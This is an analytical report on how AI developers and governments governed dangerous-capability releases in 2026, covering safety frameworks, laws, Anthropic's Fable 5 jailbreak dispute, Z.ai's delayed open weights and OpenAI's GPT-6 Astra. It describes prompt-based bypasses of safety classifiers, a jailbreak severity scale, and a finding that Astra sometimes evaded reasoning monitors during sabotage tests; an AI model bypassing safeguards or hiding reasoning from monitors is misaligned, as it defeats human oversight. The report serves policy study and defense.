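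The log shows that Meta's framework became stricter in one way and looser in another. A model used to reach the upper ratings only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning it was the essential factor. Now it only has to "substantially contribute", so more models should qualify. But the required response to a high rating changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the response to a critical rating changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The log entry gives no reason for these changes.

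As a result, Meta's decisions now depend more on its estimate of residual risk. A mistake about how well safeguards work could now lead Meta to release a dangerous model. Such a mistake mattered less under the old wording, because a high rating was itself a reason not to release. The officials who approve a release also run the process that assesses it, although an internal governance team periodically reviews that process and Meta's board oversees compliance.

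### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and its Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers that sign the Code must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria. The December 2024 draft would have required them to state when they would stop developing or deploying a model because their safeguards couldn't keep the risk below an unacceptable level. Under this approach, as under the Seoul promise, adequate safeguards can make a dangerous model acceptable.

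According to Tse and colleagues, developers who publish the weights of a model with systemic risk under an open license must still evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model becomes legally responsible as its provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

That last rule could cover a company that retrains an open-weight model to be much better at biology. It might also cover someone who removes the safeguards, if this significantly increases the systemic risk. But regulators can enforce the rule only against people they can find, and an anonymous hobbyist can publish a copy without safeguards in an afternoon. The original developer's tests before release are therefore still the main protection.

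China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls on model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell people who download a model about the risks and their own responsibilities. Such notices can prevent accidental misuse only if they stay with the model, but usage restrictions often get lost as people modify and republish models.

California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate", the penalty gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

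In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address these laws. It serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU Code and explains how the company's practices fit California's law. According to OpenAI's announcement, the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" for its decisions about the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). Those additional practices are voluntary under the EU Code, but in California a company could be fined for breaking a published promise, even one stricter than the law requires.

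Some rules use the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models need attention. The EU's AI Act does this, as did a US executive order that the White House rescinded in January 2025. Meta applies its own framework to any model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, and to models trained with fewer if their abilities are dangerous enough. Training computing power is easy to measure before a model exists, but it doesn't reflect safeguards. Two models trained with the same amount would get the same treatment even if one developer had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data.

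Governments can also be involved before a model is released. Meta says it has to work with government officials to plan tests for some catastrophic risks, because officials have knowledge that companies lack. It also promises to give authorities, where appropriate, summaries of its assessments of models it uses internally. Neither commitment gives a government the right to run its own tests or stop a release.

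## How developers and governments decided in 2026

Between April and September 2026, three developers judged their models' hacking abilities too dangerous to give everyone without precautions. No known safeguard against hacking would have survived the publication of the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their models hosted and limited who could use the most dangerous abilities. Z.ai briefly withheld its weights, then published them. The US government also intervened once, after a developer had released its model.

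### Claude Mythos Preview and vetted access

In early April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release and gave access to only a handful of organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners in Project Glasswing, the company's program for vetted defenders.

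Vetted access reduces risk by keeping most attackers away from the model, so the developer depends less on safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 organizations can use a hosted model with no safeguards. Each has a 2% chance per year of letting an attacker in, through a dishonest employee or a stolen password, so on average one attacker a year gets access. The model could raise that attacker's chance of success by up to 50 percentage points without exceeding the earlier threshold of 0.5 added successes a year. If the model instead had safeguards and were open to all 1,000 attackers, and 5% of them could bypass the safeguards, it could raise the chances of those 50 by only one percentage point.

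This assumes that the intruder doesn't share the access and that each success does equal harm. A much more capable model would probably make each success more harmful, so the real advantage is smaller.

Tse and colleagues also list controlled downloads, in which approved users get the model's weights. That is much riskier than vetted access to a hosted model, because a single leak could reach all 1,000 attackers. In the running example, the developer could accept at most about a 9% chance that an unprotected copy circulates during the year. If 50 organizations had the weights, that would allow each one about a 0.2% chance of leaking them.

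Vetted access disadvantages everyone the developer leaves out. A small hospital, for example, has the same software flaws as a large company but is less likely to be a partner.

### Releasing Fable 5 behind classifiers

On June 9, less than three months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released two versions of its successor. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. In its launch post, Anthropic said its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release", though stricter than ideal.

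According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 passed requests about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on its answers) to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of answering them. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

The main evidence for the release was that testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic told ITPro that an external bug bounty found none in over 1,000 hours, and that outside red-teaming organizations then found none either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total testing time at thousands of hours, including work by the US government and the UK AI Security Institute.

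By the earlier calculation, testers could go 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak even if similar work would turn up one every 330 hours or so on average. Anthropic expected that somebody would probably find one eventually. It wanted universal jailbreaks to take a lot of work to develop, and it wanted to detect them quickly, which is why it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

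Anthropic also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these extra blocks a safety margin, because a bypass that gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only the harmless requests. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means useful for both attack and defence.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
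|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into systems to test them, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, responding to attacks | Allow, with some false alarms |

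The boundary between the second and third categories depends on what other models can do. Anthropic reasons that defenders benefit from finding a flaw that attackers could find anyway, but that a flaw only Fable 5 can find would give attackers something new.

### The bypass and the export directive

Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts. Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Researchers at Amazon then reported a different prompt-based bypass. With it, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

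On June 12, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its less capable models stayed available.

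The government's letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, but officials told Anthropic they had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. There was a reasonable case for acting quickly. Only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities like those Anthropic had called too dangerous to release two months earlier, and a competent team had bypassed them within days. The government couldn't be sure at first how much more the technique might unlock, and it could lift a suspension later.

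In the running example, a published bypass that works for 90% of attackers adds 4.5 successes a year. Over the 19 days of the suspension, it would add 0.23, nearly half of the year's allowance. A bypass that unlocked only minor help would add almost nothing, so the value of the suspension depended on how much help this one unlocked.

Export controls were a poor way to prevent misuse, because a person's nationality reveals little about what they will do with a model. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using the bypass. The order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, who already had permission to do security work with fewer restrictions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need nationality-based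 controls.

Anthropic complied but objected. It said that the bypass was narrow and that the flaws it had reviewed were minor, already known, and ones other public models could find without any bypass. It warned that requiring every developer to withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments." It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

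The warning about a general standard is persuasive. No developer can rule out narrow jailbreaks, so if any such jailbreak justified a suspension, no hosted model with dangerous abilities could stay on the market. Whether the Amazon bypass was harmless is a separate question that depends on what it let users do.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Kahn reports that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged that designation in court. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed the company, arguing that it had supplied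 the legal case itself by describing its product as a weapon.

### Evidence the public never saw

During the suspension, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

If these results are right, the answers in Amazon's report added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. The results are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because a bypass tested on easy flaws might also work on difficult ones that only Fable 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos-class models, but outsiders can't check this.

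Nobody has published Amazon's report or how much time or money the bypass took, and the government hasn't published its technical reasons for the directive. CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the suspension, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the department that imposed the controls, which gives its favorable verdict some weight, but Anthropic reported that verdict without test results.

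Anthropic's account also became less reassuring. Its June 12 statement described the model finding flaws but didn't mention the exploit code, which the June 30 post disclosed. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block requests to write exploits, so the bypass had produced at least one answer of a kind Anthropic considers high-risk, even if this example was easy to reproduce.

### Fable 5's return

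The government restored access in stages. On June 26, it approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organizations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

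Fable 5 returned with the added classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, users gained little safety in return for those interruptions. The safety benefit was larger if the technique could have unlocked more than that.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before broad release. It said it would notify the government of significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It opened a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

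The promise to give officials early access could matter most, because if they find a bypass before launch, the developer can fix it without taking a model away from people who already depend on it. But these are voluntary commitments by one company. Anthropic said the rules should become law and apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

### A shared scale for rating jailbreaks

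Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the bypass's severity. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The draft uses the same four criteria as the Frontier Model Forum's (added ability, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery). Reviewers score a jailbreak as follows:

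1. They first judge what it adds to tools that attackers already have. If it adds nothing, the rating is CJS-0 and the scoring stops.
2. Otherwise, they add up the scores for all four criteria to get a provisional level.
3. They may raise that level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a flaw that will take a long time to fix, or a jailbreak that is more dangerous in combination with another.

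Anthropic illustrates the first step with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then could have been severe, but it would now rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's bypass would probably rate CJS-0 by this method if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The scale therefore rests on Anthropic's main argument against the suspension, that a bypass matters only for what it adds to what attackers can already do. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it has the same problem as other comparisons with existing models. Each time someone publishes a more capable model without lasting safeguards, jailbreaks of hosted models get lower ratings, even though attackers have become more dangerous.

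A rating would also help in a dispute like June's only if developers and governments had agreed in advance who would assign it and which level would justify a suspension. In late November, Anthropic still called the scale an early draft.

### Loosening the blocks on biology and hacking

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. Anthropic couldn't rely on the comparison with other models that had helped it in the hacking dispute, because its own tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

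Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the blocks caught so many ordinary questions that they became a running joke. On August 7, Anthropic announced a new classifier, trained on rewritten rules, that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

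The 85% figure measures the benefit to users but shows almost nothing about the risk. Suppose the old classifier blocked 100,000 conversations, ten of them from people seeking a weapon. The new one would block about 15,000 whether it caught all ten or none. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "generally" still block harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no rate of missed attacks. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell whether the update made the classifier more accurate or just more lenient.

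Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that people could now use the public model to find software flaws, but not to write exploits for them. This change allowed most of what Amazon's bypass had achieved in June. Together with other improvements, it reduced interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards by about 60% per session for users of Anthropic's coding tool.

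Anthropic commissioned two outside organizations to test the new safeguards and Gray Swan to run automated attacks on them. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That claim may be weaker than the earlier one about universal jailbreaks. A little-known universal jailbreak that took great skill to use would score lower on two of the four criteria, so it might rate below critical.

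Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that only vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences could use Mythos 5.1, the least restricted version. These partners were all in the United States at first. Anthropic had also enrolled the first scientists in a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The program gives vetted researchers the biology help that Fable 5.1 withholds.

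### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights after August 14 but let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia AI later wrote its open-weight framework with Z.ai, so Wagner isn't a fully independent judge.

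Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws. Axios reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both American models beat it on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks.

Z.ai added safeguards to make the model reject malicious requests, but acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a technical review of the release, reports that Z.ai published the weights on August 25, three days before its deadline. The license is close to the permissive MIT license, apart from one clause that applies above $10 billion.

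An 11-day delay would prevent little harm by itself, about 0.14 successes at a rate of 4.5 added successes a year. It could prevent much more if defenders used the time to repair flaws before attackers got the model. Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. Fixing a flaw makes the model less useful to attackers, even if they remove all its refusals. But many organizations take longer than two weeks to install a fix.

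The delay could also have let testers find a reason not to publish. Z.ai finished its safety evaluations before publishing, but it had announced a publication date before finishing them. Tse and colleagues don't report what the security partners found. A staged release offers more protection if the developer says beforehand which results would stop it from moving to the next stage.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Thinking Machines had published Inkling's weights a month earlier for a different reason. It judged the model no more dangerous than existing open-weight models.

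There was already some evidence of attackers using open models. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. As far as Axios reports, the attack didn't involve GLM-5.3, and it is unclear how much the agents contributed.

### GPT-6 Astra's restricted abilities

In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was then in development. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

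OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested the model and strengthened its protections. In one test, experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser. Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level and released it two days later.

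OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations in its Daybreak Access program, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through another program, Daybreak Blue.

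For the general public, OpenAI relied on refusals, classifiers and monitoring. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and classifiers were in place to catch some of the requests it didn't refuse. OpenAI didn't give a combined figure for all the layers in the announcement, though that figure matters most for residual risk.

OpenAI also made Astra refuse more kinds of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. This should help against people who have already behaved suspiciously, but an attacker who opens a new account and asks careful questions may face only the standard restrictions.

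OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a weakness in the monitoring. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI had to instruct the model to do this, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules overall. But an attacker who had got past the model's refusals could presumably give it the same instructions.

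OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the standard in its own framework. It warned that the safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security. By September 29, it was using Astra to power dots, a line of agents that run all the time, according to an addition to the model's system card. Running continuously gives the monitors more activity to check.

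### The decisions compared

| Model | Danger | Safeguard relied on | Who had access | Could the developer reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Vetting of users | A handful of organizations | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hacking and help with biological weapons | Classifiers, fallback to a weaker model, monitoring | The public, except from June 12 to July 1 | Yes |
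| Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 | The same as Fable 5, with fewer blocks | Vetting of users, plus the remaining safeguards | Vetted partners, with access limited to US organizations after the suspension | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Tests by vetted partners, time for defenders to fix flaws, removable refusals | Vetted partners, then anyone | Only until August 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring, restricted access to advanced abilities | The public for most work, a small group for advanced hacking | Yes |

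The American companies could change their safeguards after release, so they didn't need to make a final judgment about how good those safeguards were. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's hacking blocks in July, relaxed its biology blocks in August and let its successor look for software flaws in September. Some of those changes may have been mistakes, but Anthropic can correct them for every user at once.

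Z.ai had to judge GLM-5.3 correctly by August 25. Of the companies discussed here, it had the least room for error, but it relied on the safeguards that were easiest to remove and published the least about what its testers had found.
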